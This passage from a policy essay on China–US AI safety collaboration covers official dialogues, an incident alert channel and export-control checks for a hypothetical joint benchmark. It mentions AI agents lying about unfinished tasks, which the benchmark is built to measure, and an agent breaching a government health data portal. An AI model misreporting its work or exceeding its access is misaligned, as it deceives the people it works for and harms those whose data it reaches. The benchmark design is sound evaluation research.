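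Concordia AI can answer the second question from its own contacts and tests, but it can't answer the first for the Chinese government, which had rejected American executives' call for a slowdown weeks earlier. The visit shows that staff at a leading American company can meet a Chinese safety group even in a tense year. There is no public sign that it led to joint research.

### The official dialogue

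Whether the official China–US dialogue has met depends on which meeting counts as the first. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, with chip export controls kept off the agenda, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's commerce ministry, quoted by Wallstreetcn (2026), called the talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade negotiations. (An earlier official dialogue had met in Geneva in May 2024.)

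Later that week Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American government considers the November session the first. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan's United Daily News, gives the date as 27 November. As of 24 November the session had not yet taken place, according to Abiri (2026) in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*.

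Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, so it would be a mistake to cite the agreement as a treaty.

The dialogue is closed to independent researchers, but they could help with questions on its agenda. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, expects officials to discuss what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly. Bessent also wants to share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

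Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Then they would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it. Two academic groups could draft a severity scale, apply it separately to 30 incidents that are already public and see where they disagree. They wouldn't need confidential information, and officials could use the results even if they rejected the scale.

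### Starting small

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, where groups pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, where they do the work together. Coordination is a good way to begin. A foreign group can repeat a published Chinese experiment, send the results to the professor who led it and ask about any differences. An independent test of Shanghai AI Lab's AgentDoG would be a good first project. Neither side needs a contract or access to the other's computers, and both learn whether the other answers emails and responds well to unfavourable results.

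If that goes well, the groups can write a short paper together. They should agree beforehand on who owns the data, whether one group can publish if the other withdraws and whether they will name the models that do badly. They can leave funding until later, because a foundation's grant for work in China may fall under the Overseas NGO Law.

### An invented example: Marta's benchmark

Marta, a hypothetical doctoral student in the Netherlands, wants to know whether agents lie about unfinished work more often in Chinese than in English. Her test gives an agent an office task that it can't complete, such as summarising a file that doesn't exist, and records whether the agent admits this. She proposes a joint benchmark of 400 such tasks to a professor at a Chinese university. The university isn't on the Entity List, but the professor also has a post at BAAI, which is on the list.

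| Check | What Marta finds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The tasks contain no hacking, biology or real company data | Low risk |
| Partner's university | It isn't on the Entity List or any sanctions list, but the tracker reports some defence research | Her university asks about the professor's own group |
| Professor's second post | BAAI is on the Entity List | Allowed if BAAI provides no money or equipment and receives no files before publication |
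| Dutch and EU export rules | The team will publish basic research, with no controlled technology | No licence |
| US export rules | The code is simple and will be public, but the university's cluster has advanced American chips | No licence for the benchmark, and no login for the partner |
| American models | OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China | Marta runs them herself and checks that the terms let her share the answers |
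| Chinese data rules | All names and documents are invented | No special procedure |
| Chinese export rules | Test questions aren't listed, but the professor also offers an unpublished agent | Share the questions and leave the agent out |
| Approval in China | The professor's university wants to see the plan | Probably yes, after some delay |

The BAAI post is the most likely reason for a refusal, since a cautious university might reject the project over it even if the lawyers found no violation. Marta could then look for a professor without such a post, or the two groups could develop their benchmarks separately and compare them after publication.

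She should begin with a pilot of 50 tasks, each in both languages. If an agent lies in 30% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so the pilot can detect only a very large difference between the languages. With 400 tasks, the margin falls to about 4.5 points. The pilot mainly tests the partnership and whether the translations are equivalent. If the Chinese version sounds like an order from a boss and the English one like a request from a friend, the results will reflect that difference in tone more than the difference in language.

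Marta's thesis shouldn't depend on the approval. If it takes six months, she can finish the English half alone and hire a translator for the rest. She would still have a paper, but the benchmark would be worse without the Chinese group, because a translator may not know how Chinese offices write about failure.

### The case for collaboration

The best argument for working together is that each country is exposed to the other's models. American companies have built products on Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Kimi. If a Chinese group helps Alibaba make Qwen more honest, Airbnb's customers benefit. Agents can also act across borders by themselves. For example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal.

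Rivals have shared safety technology in more dangerous circumstances. In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this worked because both sides gained from fewer accidents and the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety methods that meet the same two conditions are good candidates for sharing, but many won't meet them, because a method that makes a model obey its users may also make it a better product.

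Joint work also produces people who can explain the other side's tests. Triolo thinks an incident channel would need its own technical staff. If an alarming message arrived, it would help if someone on each side had already spent a year debating with the other what counts as loss of control.

### The case against, and replies

Some critics worry that collaboration will help China's companies and army catch up. The danger is greatest when researchers privately share unpublished methods, such as how to build good training environments for agents or get the best performance out of a model, and a university team should avoid doing so. Open work probably transfers little extra knowledge, because Chinese researchers already read Western safety papers closely. A public benchmark does give developers something to train towards, but if it measures honesty, that is at least a useful target.

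A foreign scientist who speaks at a conference in Shanghai can also make China's government look more responsible than it is. The government uses *anquan*, the word for safety, to describe political censorship too, and people who see an official photograph of the event can't tell which meaning applies. Refusing all contact would go too far, because most of the researchers are professors and students who don't set censorship policy. A keynote with no research behind it gives the government more to boast about than a joint paper that reports a Chinese model's failures, so scientists have more reason to be selective about speaking invitations than about joint research.

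The hardest objection to answer is that collaboration can expose partners to pressure. If a project embarrasses a Chinese company or touches on a state secret, the Chinese author can't escape the consequences by going home, as the foreign author can. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security and interests, and the wording is vague enough to worry a careful academic. Chinese-born scientists in the US have also had reason to worry. Between 2018 and 2022, the China Initiative, a US programme against economic espionage, led to charges against several academics, some of which prosecutors later dropped.

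Foreign researchers can reduce this pressure by letting the Chinese partner veto topics, keeping the project open from the start and never asking for inside information about a company. But if every Chinese partner vetoes work on political manipulation by AI, joint research will contain very little on it, and readers may conclude that the problem is small. Groups outside China will have to do that work alone, and joint papers should state which subjects they left out.

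Political conditions could also get worse. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest American chip limits in the same week that Xi promised Trump more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A three-year project with shared equipment could become illegal halfway through. A six-month benchmark that either side could finish alone is a better first project, because much less would be lost if the collaboration had to stop.
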